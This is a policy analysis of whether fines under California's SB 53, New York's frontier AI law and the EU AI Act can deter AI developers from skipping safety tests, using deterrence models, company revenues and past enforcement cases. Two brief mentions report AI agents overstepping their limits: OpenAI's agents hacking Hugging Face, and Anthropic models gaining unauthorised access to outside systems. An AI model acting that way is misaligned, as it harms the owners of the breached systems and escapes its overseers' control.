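Suppose a breach would earn a company $2 million and the penalty is $10 million. If the company has a 30 percent chance of having to pay, the expected penalty is $3 million and it does better by complying. If the chance is 10 percent, the expected penalty is $1 million and it does better by breaking the law.

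How large the penalty ought to be is a separate question. Polinsky and Shavell start from the harm, h, that the breach does to other people, and set the expected penalty equal to it:

p × F = h, so F = h / p

If a breach does $10 million of harm and the company always pays, a $10 million penalty is enough. If the company pays for only one breach in ten, the penalty has to be $100 million, because that single payment has to cover the harm from all ten. At one in a hundred, it has to be $1 billion. The penalty should also cover the government's cost of imposing it. If a lawsuit cost California $2 million, that alone would take the recommended penalty past the $1 million cap.

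A government with few investigators can partly make up for the shortage with larger fines, since halving the chance of catching a violation (p) and doubling the fine (F) leaves the expected penalty unchanged. This helps the European Commission, which has a high cap on fines and a small AI Office. California cannot fine a developer more than $1 million per violation, so the expected penalty for one violation could not exceed that amount even if the state caught every offender.

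The two tests can give different answers. A breach that earns $30 million and does $1 million of expected harm would still be profitable under a penalty of h / p. On Polinsky and Shavell's assumptions, that is the right result, because the gain exceeds the harm. But none of the three laws makes an exception for profitable breaches, so the test of whether they deter is the first one, whether they make a breach unprofitable. The second test is more useful for judging whether a cap is reasonable.

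For AI developers, h is very hard to estimate. Because the laws penalise breaches and not accidents, the relevant harm is the damage from an accident multiplied by how much the breach raises its probability. Polinsky and Shavell note that penalties for breaches can be much smaller than penalties for the accident itself, which helps when the offender could not pay for the damage. An AI developer could realistically be unable to pay. Anthropic, which sold shares to the public in November 2026, warned in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

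The table assumes an accident that costs $1 billion, roughly the minimum property damage that counts as a catastrophe under the state laws, and a company that pays for one breach in five.

| How much the breach raises the chance of the accident | Expected harm | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $100,000 | $500,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1 million | $5 million |
| 1 in 100 | $10 million | $50 million |

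California's cap is high enough to deter in the first row of the table but far too low in the third. Nobody knows which row describes a skipped safety test. A worse accident would raise every figure in the table.

### What the companies earn

Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta reported 2025 revenue of about $403 billion and $201 billion, respectively, in their audited accounts. The figures for OpenAI and Anthropic come from press reports. OpenAI's revenue was $13.07 billion, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). Anthropic's was nearly $4.6 billion, according to Dina's *'We must pay Google the difference'* (2026), which cites a Reuters report on Anthropic's draft prospectus.

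A fine decided in 2026 would depend on 2025 turnover. The table stays in dollars because three percent is the same share in any currency.

| Company | Revenue | EU cap | California cap as a share of revenue | New York cap for a later violation, as a share | California maximums that equal the EU cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, 2025 | $403 billion | $12.1 billion | 0.0002% | 0.0007% | 12,100 |
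| Meta, 2025 | $201 billion | $6.0 billion | 0.0005% | 0.0015% | 6,000 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.07 billion | $392 million | 0.008% | 0.023% | 392 |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.6 billion | $138 million | 0.022% | 0.065% | 138 |
| Anthropic, 2026 estimate | $50.2 billion | $1.5 billion | 0.002% | 0.006% | 1,500 |

The first two rows assume that the Commission can count the whole group's sales, which is unsettled.

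The last row matters more than the one above it because the Commission is very unlikely to fine a model provider before 2027, when the preceding financial year will be 2026. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was $16,286 million in the first half of 2026 and $16,956 million in the third quarter. If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the total for the year will be about $50.2 billion. Anthropic's EU cap will then be almost eleven times what it was a year earlier, while its California cap will still be $1 million, or about ten minutes of revenue.

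OpenAI's cap will rise too, though probably by less. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) puts the company's annualised revenue at about $50 billion, based on its recent pace of sales. Its turnover for the year should be lower, because revenue was $10 billion in the third quarter, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*, and smaller in earlier quarters. Its EU cap looks likely to be around $1 billion.

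The maximum EU fine is 3 percent of turnover, which can be a much larger share of profit. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin, which excludes share-based pay and charitable charges, was 15 percent in the third quarter, according to Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. At that margin, the maximum fine would take a fifth of a year's adjusted operating profit. OpenAI made no profit in 2025. It spent $34 billion that year, according to a Financial Times report cited by Stan (2026), *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*.

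Both companies could still pay. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, about a hundred times its likely maximum EU fine for 2026.

### Releasing a model three weeks early

Birch, whose turnover is €40 billion, has promised in its safety framework to test whether each new model can help with cyberattacks. The test takes three weeks. A rival is about to release a similar model, so Birch skips the test and launches at once.

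If the early launch brings in €200 million of extra sales, about 9 percent of what Birch normally sells in three weeks, then at a margin of 15 percent the gain is €30 million. The true gain could be higher, because some of the customers Birch wins from its rival will stay for years, or lower, because others would have waited for a later launch. For simplicity, one euro equals one dollar here.

A penalty deters Birch if the probability of paying it is higher than g / F.

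| Penalty | Size | Probability needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| One violation in California | $1 million | Cannot deter |
| One later violation in New York | $3 million | Cannot deter |
| Six violations in each state | $22 million | Cannot deter |
| An EU fine as large as X's | €120 million | 25 percent |
| The maximum EU fine | €1.2 billion | 2.5 percent |

Even if both states were certain to catch Birch, counted six violations each and won the maximum penalty for every one, Birch would keep €8 million of its gain. In the EU, deterrence depends on how large a fine the Commission is willing to impose. If Birch thinks it has a 20 percent chance of being fined, the fine would have to be more than €150 million to deter it. That is an eighth of the cap, but more than the Commission fined X for three infringements combined.

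For either EU fine, the Commission would also have to show that skipping the test breached the Act's own duty to evaluate the model.

The result depends heavily on the assumed gain. If skipping the test were worth only €500,000 to Birch, the California penalty for a single violation would deter it at any probability above 50 percent. If it were worth €300 million, neither that penalty nor an EU fine of €120 million could deter it, and the maximum EU fine would do so only at a probability above 25 percent.

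### The argument that the penalties cannot deter

Critics who call the penalties a cost of doing business are relying on four premises:

1. Companies break a rule whenever they expect to gain more than they lose.
2. The gain from a breach is larger than the penalty.
3. Enforcers are unlikely to detect and prove a breach.
4. Getting caught costs a company nothing except the penalty.

The argument doesn't need the third premise, about detection, for the state penalties. If a company gains more from a breach than the maximum penalty, even certain detection would not deter it. For the EU fine, the argument depends mostly on that premise, because few breaches are worth more than 3 percent of a company's turnover.

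### Whether companies calculate like this

The first premise roughly describes how large companies make commercial decisions. Competition adds to the pressure, as Anthropic argued when it supported SB 53.

On the other hand, the large developers published safety frameworks before the law required them, which a company that cared only about penalties would not have done. Many companies also treat everyday legal compliance as a fixed requirement. A legal department that learns of a reporting deadline will normally put it in the calendar without working out the odds of a lawsuit.

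The people who decide may also have different interests from the company. A manager whose bonus depends on a launch date would not pay the fine, as neither state law penalises individual managers. Polinsky and Shavell argue that a company facing the right expected fine will monitor and reward its staff accordingly, but a $1 million penalty gives a company little reason to change its bonuses. Staff can also give a company a reason to comply. Anthropic's prospectus warned that employees who joined for its safety mission might leave if they felt that it was not living up to those values, according to *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). The same filing shows that the company's seven co-founders hold most of the power, so their personal views could matter more than any estimate of expected penalties.

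The premise therefore seems weakest for routine duties and strongest for a decision like Birch's, where a lot of money depends on a few weeks and senior managers make the choice themselves.

### What a breach is worth

Developers will pay a great deal for speed. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5 billion, or $1 million every 27 minutes, on computing under short-term contracts, which it said cost significantly more than its long-term ones. A company that pays such a premium to have computing power now would presumably also put a high value on launching a model three weeks sooner.

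Enforcing a company's own rules can be expensive too. Anthropic estimated that 5 to 7 percent of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be violating its usage policies. That is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion of its revenue for the first nine months. Usage policies are not the same as a safety framework, and Anthropic did find these customers, but the figure shows roughly how much a less careful company might earn by taking longer to find violators.

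Most duties in the state laws are very different. Publishing a transparency report or sending an incident report takes a few weeks of staff time at most, and Anthropic says many developers already followed such practices. If a transparency report costs $200,000 to prepare, a $1 million penalty deters a developer from skipping it whenever the chance of being penalized is above 20 percent. A missing report is also easy to spot. A court might order less than the maximum for a first offence, but even a $300,000 penalty would be enough if the state reliably asked for it.

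Breaking a framework may also be worth less than it seems because both state laws let a developer change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that SB 53 basically requires a company to "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it". Birch could therefore lawfully drop the cyberattack test from its framework, launch three weeks early and keep the whole €30 million.

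So by secretly breaking its promise, Birch avoids only the embarrassment of announcing the change. If avoiding that embarrassment is worth $500,000 to Birch, California's penalty might well deter the secret breach, but no one would be safer, because Birch would skip the test either way. Raising the cap to $100 million would not change that, since a company owes no penalty for breaking a promise it has already withdrawn. In the EU, Birch would still have to evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, whatever its framework said.

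The second premise therefore holds for valuable shortcuts but not for paperwork. In California and New York, however, the bigger weakness is that developers can often take these shortcuts legally.

### The chance of having to pay

A skipped test leaves no victim and may leave no public trace. Enforcers have few ways to detect a skipped test, and none had imposed a penalty by December 2026. A developer could therefore reasonably estimate its own chance of paying a penalty at a few percent.

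Mistakes and unclear rules lower the deterrent further. Polinsky and Shavell show that what matters is the difference between what a company expects to pay if it breaks the rule and what it expects to pay if it complies. Let p be the chance that the enforcer brings a case, a the chance that a guilty company escapes, and c the chance that an innocent one loses. The company complies if:

p × (1 − a − c) × F > g

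Suppose the Commission would bring a case against Birch 40 percent of the time. Because the rule is vague, Birch would win 40 percent of the cases it deserved to lose and lose 10 percent of those it deserved to win. The effective probability is then 0.4 × (0.6 − 0.1), or 20 percent. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, OpenAI could defend itself by calling its own framework ambiguous. Settlements also weaken deterrence, since a company normally settles only on terms it prefers to a trial.

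The same dispute is also evidence against the premise. Outsiders found the alleged breach within days and for free, but their accusation did not lead to a lawsuit or a judgment. Secrets are also hard to keep in a large company. Anthropic had 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, and if a test were skipped, some of the people who would have run it would know.

An accident would expose many hidden breaches, because investigators would go through the developer's records. But this adds less to deterrence than one might expect. Suppose that Birch has a 5 percent chance of paying if nothing goes wrong and a 90 percent chance if the model causes a serious incident, and that the chance of such an incident is 1 in 100. The overall probability is:

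0.99 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.90 = 0.0585

That probability is under 6 percent, barely higher than it would be without the accident, so the EU fine would have to exceed €513 million to deter Birch from skipping the test.

Companies respond to how likely they think a penalty is, which can differ from the true probability. The AI Office's letters to more than 30 companies and California's lawsuit against OpenAI probably raised their estimates, even without a fine. But if the Commission spends two years asking questions and then closes its files, developers will lower their estimates, and deterrence will fall even if the cap on fines stays the same.

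### Lost customers, investors and markets

The fourth premise is the easiest to doubt. If a company also loses L in profit when an enforcer catches it, it complies if:

p × (F + L) > g

If Birch faced a 20 percent chance of a $1 million penalty in California, L would have to be more than €149 million. At a 15 percent margin, that is the profit on about €1 billion in lost sales, or 2.5 percent of a year's turnover. The California penalty would be negligible by comparison, but the finding that Birch had broken the law could still deter it.

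A loss of that size is plausible for a company with a few very large customers. Anthropic's five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or 5 percent each on average. If Birch's revenue were as concentrated, losing one of its five largest customers for six months would cause such a loss. Many of Anthropic's largest customers have no long-term contract and could reduce or stop their spending, according to the draft prospectus that Dina describes.

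There is little evidence that customers leave over safety. OpenAI's revenue rose by nearly 50 percent in the quarter in which its agents hacked Hugging Face. Its annualised revenue was then flat from the end of September to the end of November, and its quarterly results were almost 20 percent below its own projections. The incidents may have put off some customers, but competition and falling prices could explain the weak results just as well. Anthropic's prospectus mentions about $600 million in lost revenue from price cuts and discounts between the second and third quarters.

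Similarly, Anthropic warned investors that its dispute with the Pentagon could cause "significant reputational harm" and lead customers to delay or cancel purchases, yet its revenue grew by 47 percent in the third quarter, during the dispute. The dispute began because Anthropic refused to drop restrictions on how the military could use its models, so a developer can lose business by keeping its rules as well as by breaking them.

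Investors could become a stronger deterrent as these companies join the stock market. Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, reports that the offering valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion. A 0.1 percent fall in the share price would cost its shareholders $1.5 billion, as much as the maximum EU fine on its estimated turnover for 2026. But shares move by more than that on an ordinary day, so managers would probably not notice such a fall or connect it to a late incident report.

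A company takes a greater risk by misleading investors. People who buy shares in a public offering can sue under federal securities law if the registration statement contained a materially false claim. Anthropic (2026) announced an offering of 980 million shares. In an offering of that size, if the share price fell to $1 below the offer price because a claim about safety testing turned out to be false, buyers could seek up to $980 million. No state cap applies to those claims. Companies reduce the risk of a lawsuit by warning investors about a wide range of risks, and Anthropic's prospectus has about 94 pages of risk factors, including incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. These warnings also disclose information that a private company could have kept quiet.

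The other large loss is exclusion from a market. Polinsky and Shavell treat this as a separate sanction because it removes the offender's ability to do harm as well as punishing it. Of the three frontier AI laws, only the EU's allows it. Birch's model brings in €8 billion a year from European customers, so a three-week withdrawal would cost Birch €460 million in sales and about €69 million in profit. That lost profit is more than twice what Birch gained by launching three weeks early. A 20 percent chance of a three-week withdrawal would not be enough to deter Birch, but a 20 percent chance of a seven-week withdrawal would.

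Because of these losses, the penalties can deter violations. But the losses don't show that the state caps are high enough, because most of them would follow from any public finding of a breach, whether the penalty was $1 million or $10,000. For deterrence, it is therefore more important for an attorney general to bring a case than to win a large sum.

### The worry that the fines are too large

Some people worry that the EU fine is too large. If an honest incident report can lead to a fine of hundreds of millions, a developer may prefer not to report the incident.

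The model supports this worry. Suppose an incident at Birch reveals a breach that carries a €120 million fine, and the Commission has a 20 percent chance of discovering the breach without Birch's help. Hiding the incident then has an expected cost of €24 million. If reporting the incident makes the full fine certain, Birch saves €96 million on average by hiding it.

Polinsky and Shavell's solution is to make the fine for self-reporting slightly lower than the expected cost of staying silent. Here it would be just under €24 million. Birch would then report the breach, which would still cost it almost as much as before. Article 101 does not guarantee such a discount, but the Commission has enough discretion to give one and could announce it in advance. Competition authorities already do something similar for cartel members who confess.

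The other solution is a heavy fine for concealment. Without a discount for reporting, the Commission would have to add €480 million to Birch's fine for hiding an incident to make hiding it as expensive, on average, as reporting it. The total fine would then be €600 million, and a 20 percent chance of paying that averages €120 million. The EU cap allows a fine that large. In California, the maximum penalty for hiding a reportable incident is usually $1 million, which averages $200,000 at the same 20 percent chance. A developer that has watched the state sue OpenAI may well think that staying silent is worth more than that. Low caps can therefore discourage reporting too, if the penalty for hiding an incident is smaller than the trouble that a report would bring.

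The second fear is that developers will keep their models out of Europe. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its image-and-text models in the EU, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. Its complaint was mainly about data protection law, but large enough fines under the AI Act could have the same effect.

A big developer is unlikely to withdraw completely from Europe because of the fines. Birch makes about €1.2 billion of profit a year on European sales of €8 billion, at a 15 percent margin, which equals its maximum fine. Leaving would make financial sense only if Birch expected the maximum fine every year. If the chance of that fine is 5 percent a year, the expected cost is €60 million a year, and Birch can reduce it by complying. Delaying a European launch by a few weeks while lawyers check the documents is much cheaper than leaving, so developers are more likely to delay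 launches than to withdraw.

Small developers have a better reason to stay out of the EU market, because the maximum fine does not shrink with their sales. A start-up that earns €500,000 a year in profit from European customers and sees a 5 percent chance of a €15 million fine faces an expected fine of €750,000. The Commission would almost certainly fine it far less, since every fine must be proportionate, but a nervous founder might not rely on that.

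At least one large developer seems unworried by bigger penalties. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, Anthropic proposed in June 2026 that civil penalties be tied to global annual revenue and rise with repeated violations, and that governments be able to block dangerous models. The proposal may partly reflect self-interest, because larger fines benefit a company that expects to comply more easily than its rivals. Still, it seems inconsistent with the idea that revenue-based fines would drive such companies out of a market.

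## What past fines on large companies have changed

No company has yet paid a penalty under the three frontier AI laws, so the best evidence on deterrence comes from penalties under other laws. Regulators have repeatedly fined Meta, Google and other large companies, mostly for far less than the legal maximum. The companies usually made their clearest changes after receiving an order with a deadline.

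### How much of the cap the EU uses

The table covers three EU laws: data protection law, the DSA and the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which sets competition rules for the largest platforms.

| Company and date | Law and cap | Fine | Share of turnover | Share of cap | Time from opening the case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, May 2023 | Data protection, 4% | €1.2 billion | 1.1% | 27% | 33 months |
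| Apple, April 2025 | DMA, 10% | €500 million | 0.14% | 1.4% | 13 months |
| Meta, April 2025 | DMA, 10% | €200 million | 0.13% | 1.3% | 13 months |
| TikTok, May 2025 | Data protection, 4% | €530 million | 0.4% | 9% | 44 months |
| X, December 2025 | DSA, 6% | €120 million | 5% | 80% | 24 months |
| AliExpress, July 2026 | DSA, 6% | €550 million | 0.4% | 7% | 28 months |
| Google, July 2026 | DMA, 10% | €890 million | 0.25% | 2.5% | 28 months |
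| Temu, 2026 | DSA, 6% | €200 million | 0.4% | 7% | Under 24 months |

The percentages, except X's, are estimates based on group turnover. The turnover of TikTok's owner, ByteDance, comes from press reports. The turnover figures for the owners of AliExpress and Temu are a year older than the ones the Commission would have used, so their percentages are probably slightly too high.

The fine on AliExpress for failing to stop sales of counterfeit, unsafe and illegal products was the largest under the DSA up to then, according to *AliExpress fine* (Stan, 2026). Three days later, the Commission fined Google for favouring its own search results and restricting app developers (Stanciuc, 2026, *Google fined €890M in its first Digital Markets Act penalty*). *EU fines Google US$1 billion, risking US fury* (South China Morning Post, 2026) describes this as the largest total against one company under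 the DMA. But it was only a fortieth of the maximum fine.

X is the exception, because its fine was about 80 percent of a single cap if press reports are right that its 2024 revenue was about $2.7 billion. X publishes no accounts. Euronews (2025) called the fine well below the maximum, which is correct if the cap applies to each of the three breaches separately, as the Commission held, or if the turnover of Elon Musk's other companies counts.

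If the Commission fined Birch, the hypothetical AI developer with a turnover of €40 billion, the same shares of turnover as the other companies in the table, Birch would pay between about €50 million and €430 million. If skipping a safety test earned Birch €30 million, the lower fine would deter it only if the chance of paying were above 60 percent, and the higher one only if the chance were above 7 percent. Birch could not safely assume the lower fine, because the Commission might punish skipping a safety test more severely than an unfair app store rule.

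The cases were also slow compared with the pace of AI development. The Google case took 28 months, long enough for a developer to replace both the model under investigation and the promises it made about that model. METR's *Published company policies* lists five versions of Anthropic's safety framework since February 2026.

### What the companies did next

The largest fine in the table changed little by itself. The Irish data protection authority fined Meta for sending Europeans' data to the United States without adequate protection, and ordered it to suspend the transfers within five months. Before the deadline, a new data agreement between the EU and the United States took effect and allowed the transfers to continue. The fine may have added to the pressure for that agreement, but Meta did not have to redesign its service.

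The Irish data protection authority investigated TikTok for sending European users' data to China. During the investigation, TikTok told the authority that it did not store such data on servers there. In April 2025 it admitted that it had found some on Chinese servers, and the authority opened a second inquiry that July. The AI Office could also receive inaccurate information when it relies on a developer's written answers.

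Apple's case is a better example of a penalty changing conduct. The Commission gave Apple 60 days to let app developers direct customers to cheaper offers elsewhere, and threatened periodic penalty payments if it refused. These could have reached about €49 million a day, enough to match the €500 million fine in just over ten days. On the last day, Apple met part of the Commission's demand by relaxing its rules, but it also brought in new fees that protected much of its income. Article 101 of the AI Act probably doesn't let the Commission impose periodic penalty payments.

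Meta began changing its advertising model in November 2024, while the Commission was still investigating, and agreed to further changes after the fine. From January 2026 it offered Europeans a choice of less personalised advertising. Euronews' *The EU’s DMA* (June 2026) described the law's wider results as "fines, delayed features and unclear benefits".

Two companies fined under the DSA have since produced plans to fix their breaches. The Commission opened its case against X on 18 December 2023, according to Bellissens's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (2026). It accepted X's plan on 15 July 2026, seven months after the fine, according to BSS's *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations* (2026). Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports that X is still contesting the fine in court, with the US government's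 support. The Commission accepted Temu's plan in October, according to Euronews' *Temu falls into line as EU backs its action plan* (2026). These plans are only promises, but anyone can later check whether X's "verified" badge has changed or whether an illegal product is still on sale on Temu.

Outsiders usually can't check whether an AI developer ran a test properly before releasing a model, so the closest EU parallel is a case about risk assessment. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta had not properly assessed or reduced the risk of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) states that Meta's first four annual risk reports identified the risk, but that the risk stayed largely unchanged.

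The duty is similar to the AI Act's duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and the case shows that the Commission is willing to judge the substance of a risk report. It also shows that this is hard, since the Commission opened the case in April 2024 and had only a preliminary finding two years and seven months later. The Commission could point to millions of scam advertisements that people had already seen, but a developer that underestimates the risk of a catastrophe may leave no such evidence until the catastrophe happens.

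The Commission added ChatGPT to the DSA's list of very large search engines in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). OpenAI is therefore subject to the DSA's 6 percent cap on fines as well as the AI Act's 3 percent cap.

### US penalties with monitors and orders

In July 2019, 16 months after confirming its investigation, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a $5 billion penalty against Facebook for breaking a 2012 privacy order. The penalty was 9 percent of the company's 2018 revenue, a larger share than any EU fine in the table. The law capped penalties at $42,530 per violation, so the FTC would have needed about 118,000 violations to reach the total, which was easy given Facebook's huge number of users. An AI developer that skips one test would commit far fewer violations.

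The settlement also imposed a 20-year order that required Facebook to create a privacy committee on its board, submit to regular outside assessments and have Mark Zuckerberg personally certify its compliance. Meta said in early 2025 that it had spent more than $8 billion on its privacy programme since 2019. It would surely have spent some of that anyway, but the order may have cost more than the penalty. In 2023 the FTC accused Meta of failing to comply fully with the order, which Meta denied.

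New York's DFS has often combined penalties with supervision. In January 2023 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase agreed to pay DFS a $50 million penalty, about 1.6 percent of its 2022 revenue, and to spend another $50 million on compliance. Coinbase had a backlog of more than 100,000 alerts about possibly suspicious transactions. DFS had installed an independent monitor during its investigation, about a year before the settlement.

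In an earlier DFS case, the bank Standard Chartered paid $340 million in 2012 over transactions with Iran and accepted a monitor. The monitor discovered that the bank's systems were failing to flag risky payments, and DFS fined the bank another $300 million in 2014. The first penalty, about 2 percent of annual income, had not made the bank fix its controls, but DFS found out within two years because of the monitor.

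A monitor would suit AI developers well, because their most important breaches happen inside the company. But DFS had more power over Coinbase and Standard Chartered, which needed its licence to do business in New York, whereas an AI developer only has to file a disclosure statement. Neither state's frontier AI law provides for monitors, though an attorney general could ask for one in a settlement.

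California's privacy settlements are the closest guide to the amounts its attorney general might accept. The state's privacy law allows penalties of about $2,500 for an ordinary violation and $7,500 for an intentional one. In July 2025 the health website Healthline agreed to pay $1.55 million. Disney agreed to pay $2.75 million in February 2026, two years after the state began a sweep of streaming services. Disney's settlement was the largest under the law up to then and equaled 0.003 percent of its annual revenue.

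Disney also had to apply a customer's opt-out from data sales across its services. Customers can test whether it does, and many had a personal reason to complain. The settlements suggest that California will pursue a large company over a fairly small sum, which matters for deterrence, and that it may settle for a few million dollars even when it could argue for thousands of violations.

### What happens to share prices

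Even a small fine could deter a company if it lowers the share price. Event studies measure this effect by comparing how the share price moves around an announcement with how it would be expected to move given the wider market.

*The impact of GDPR infringement fines on the market value of firms* (Ford et al., 2023) examined 25 data protection fines. The companies lost an average of 1 percent of their market value within three days, usually far more than the fine. For Anthropic, a fall of that size would cost shareholders about ten times its likely maximum EU fine. The average is rough because it comes from only 25 cases, and shares don't always fall. Facebook's rose by nearly 2 percent when news of its FTC settlement leaked. Investors had expected a large penalty and seem to have welcomed the end of the uncertainty.

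Competition cases have larger effects. Aguzzoni, Langus and Motta (2013) found in *The Effect of EU Antitrust Investigations and Fines on a Firm's Valuation* that a surprise inspection cut a company's share price by about 3 percent and a decision against it by 3 to 4 percent. The fine explained less than a tenth of the total loss. They attribute most of the rest to the profits a company loses when it has to stop breaking the law. An AI developer would lose profits in this way only if the enforcer ended a profitable practice, such as releasing models before testing them.

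Two other studies are less encouraging for AI safety. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) examined British financial enforcement and found that companies' reputational losses were nearly nine times their fines, but only when they had wronged their own customers or investors. It found no such loss when the victims were third parties. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) examined 478 violations and found that companies' market value fell by about as much as the legal penalties, which suggests that investors were reacting to the penalties rather than the pollution.

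The victims of an AI catastrophe would mostly be third parties. A developer that weakens its protection against misuse for biological weapons puts strangers at risk, while its customers may find the model more helpful. This evidence suggests that the developer's market value would fall by little more than the penalty itself, which in California is usually $1 million. If a developer makes false statements to customers or investors, a fall in its share price could account for much of the punishment.

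### Whether companies offend again

The US Justice Department said in 2021 that between 10 and 20 percent of its major corporate criminal settlements involved companies that had settled with it before. Large companies have more opportunities to break the law, and nobody knows how many would have offended again without a penalty, so this figure does not show that penalties fail. *Deterring Corporate Crime* (Simpson and Koper, 1992) followed 38 companies charged with serious competition offences and found only limited evidence that punishment kept them from reoffending.

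The evidence on pollution is much more favourable to fines. *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) studied more than 200 American pulp and paper mills. One additional fine reduced violations in the following year by about two-thirds across the state where it was imposed. Other mills improved almost as much as the fined mill, apparently because they now took the regulator seriously. Warnings and other non-monetary sanctions had no detectable effect.

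If this carried over to AI, the first fine on a developer would strongly affect other developers too, and its size might matter less than the fact that an enforcer had imposed it. There are only a few frontier developers and they watch each other closely, which should help the effect carry over. But the mills had to measure their discharges and report them every month, so the regulator could see most violations. A developer that has secretly skipped a test may respond to a rival's fine only by hiding the omission more carefully.

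### When a small fine becomes a price

In *A Fine Is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) tested a very small fine in a 20-week study of ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. After four weeks, six of the centres began fining parents 10 shekels, about $3, for collecting a child more than ten minutes late, while the other four had no fine.

Lateness at the six centres rose to about twice its earlier level and stayed there after the centres dropped the fine in week 17. Parents had apparently felt some obligation to the teachers, and the fine let them treat the extra time as something they could buy. The fine was low, at 0.7 percent of the monthly fee, and the experiment did not test whether a much larger fine would have worked.

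A $1 million penalty under SB 53 is 0.0025 percent of Birch's turnover. If Birch's managers had kept its safety promises out of a sense of duty, a small, known fine might make breaking them feel like an ordinary business decision. Managers might continue to see it that way even if the law were repealed.

However, there are good reasons to doubt that this would happen. Parents paid quietly and nobody accused them of wrongdoing, while a developer would face a public lawsuit. The centres charged automatically, so parents knew what lateness cost, but Birch would not know in advance how a court would count violations or whether customers would object. And before SB 53, breaking a safety framework usually carried no legal penalty, so it is odd to think of $1 million as a discount. The experiment is better evidence against routine small settlements, from which developers would learn what a breach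 costs.

### Training-data summaries before and after August 2026

The AI Act required providers to publish summaries of their training data, but for the first year the Commission could not fine them. That year was close to a test of whether the duty alone was enough. If it was, most summaries should have appeared in that time.

OpenAI released GPT-5 days after the EU's training data transparency duty began in August 2025, and Google released Gemini 3 that November. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* found that both companies described their training data only briefly, much as they had for earlier models. Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* suggested that they were taking advantage of the European Commission's lack of enforcement powers.

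| Date | Summaries found | Models still missing one |
|---|---|---|
| 12 January 2026 | 5 | No count |
| 7 August 2026 | 39 | 20 |
| Early December 2026 | 80 | 46 |

The January figure comes from *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026), which found no summaries from major providers. The August figure comes from the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), and the latest comes from the same group's *GPAI Training Transparency*. In mid-2026 a blogger, Maynard, counted summaries for only 11 models and noted that Anthropic, Mistral and xAI had filed none. All three had published summaries by 7 August, days after the Commission gained its enforcement powers.

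That timing is hard to explain without the threat of fines. Nobody had paid a fine, and the AI Office did not make its first formal requests until 24 August. Providers may have planned all along to publish by the enforcement date, which would also be a response to enforcement.

The number of summaries later grew, but the share of models with one did not. In August about 66 percent of the models that the lab thought needed a summary had one, and by December 63 percent did, though the figures are not strictly comparable because the lab was checking more models by then. Google accounted for 14 of the 46 missing summaries. In August the lab had found a summary from only one Chinese provider, MiniMax, but it later found others from DeepSeek, ByteDance and Tencent.

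The summaries are mostly poor. The lab grades OpenAI's and Anthropic's between C and C+ for transparency, and D+ for usefulness. In August it found that no provider had listed the websites it collected data from, although the official template asks for them. Some used phrases such as "may use", which leave it unclear whether the company did so. These are the lab's own grades, and the AI Office may be more lenient. But the French start-up Pleias earned an A+ for both transparency and usefulness, so a full answer is possible.

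OpenAI and Anthropic responded in the same way to a separate California law on training data. *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that they filed broad descriptions that kept close to the law's minimum wording.

So the prospect of a fine can get even the largest developers to publish a missing document within weeks. But a summary takes little work to write, and anyone can see whether it exists. There is no comparable count of safety tests that developers ran because of the AI Act.

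### Safety frameworks after SB 53

The effect of SB 53 is harder to measure because the large developers had safety frameworks long before it. Twelve companies published one after an AI summit in Seoul in 2024, though they faced no penalty for refusing. In late 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six others, including Mistral, that had promised to publish one but had not.

The voluntary frameworks were often weak. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored all twelve shortly before SB 53 took effect. A company that copied the best practice from each of its peers would have scored 54 percent, three times the median. Other kinds of voluntary openness were declining. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that on an index of what developers disclose, Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral's from 55 to 18.

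Since then, frameworks have become fuller. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated theirs as the US and EU deadlines approached. Meta gave more detail on how it identifies risks. The timing suggests that the laws helped, but CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the state measures that became law mirror existing industry practice. A developer could therefore comply by continuing much of what it already did.

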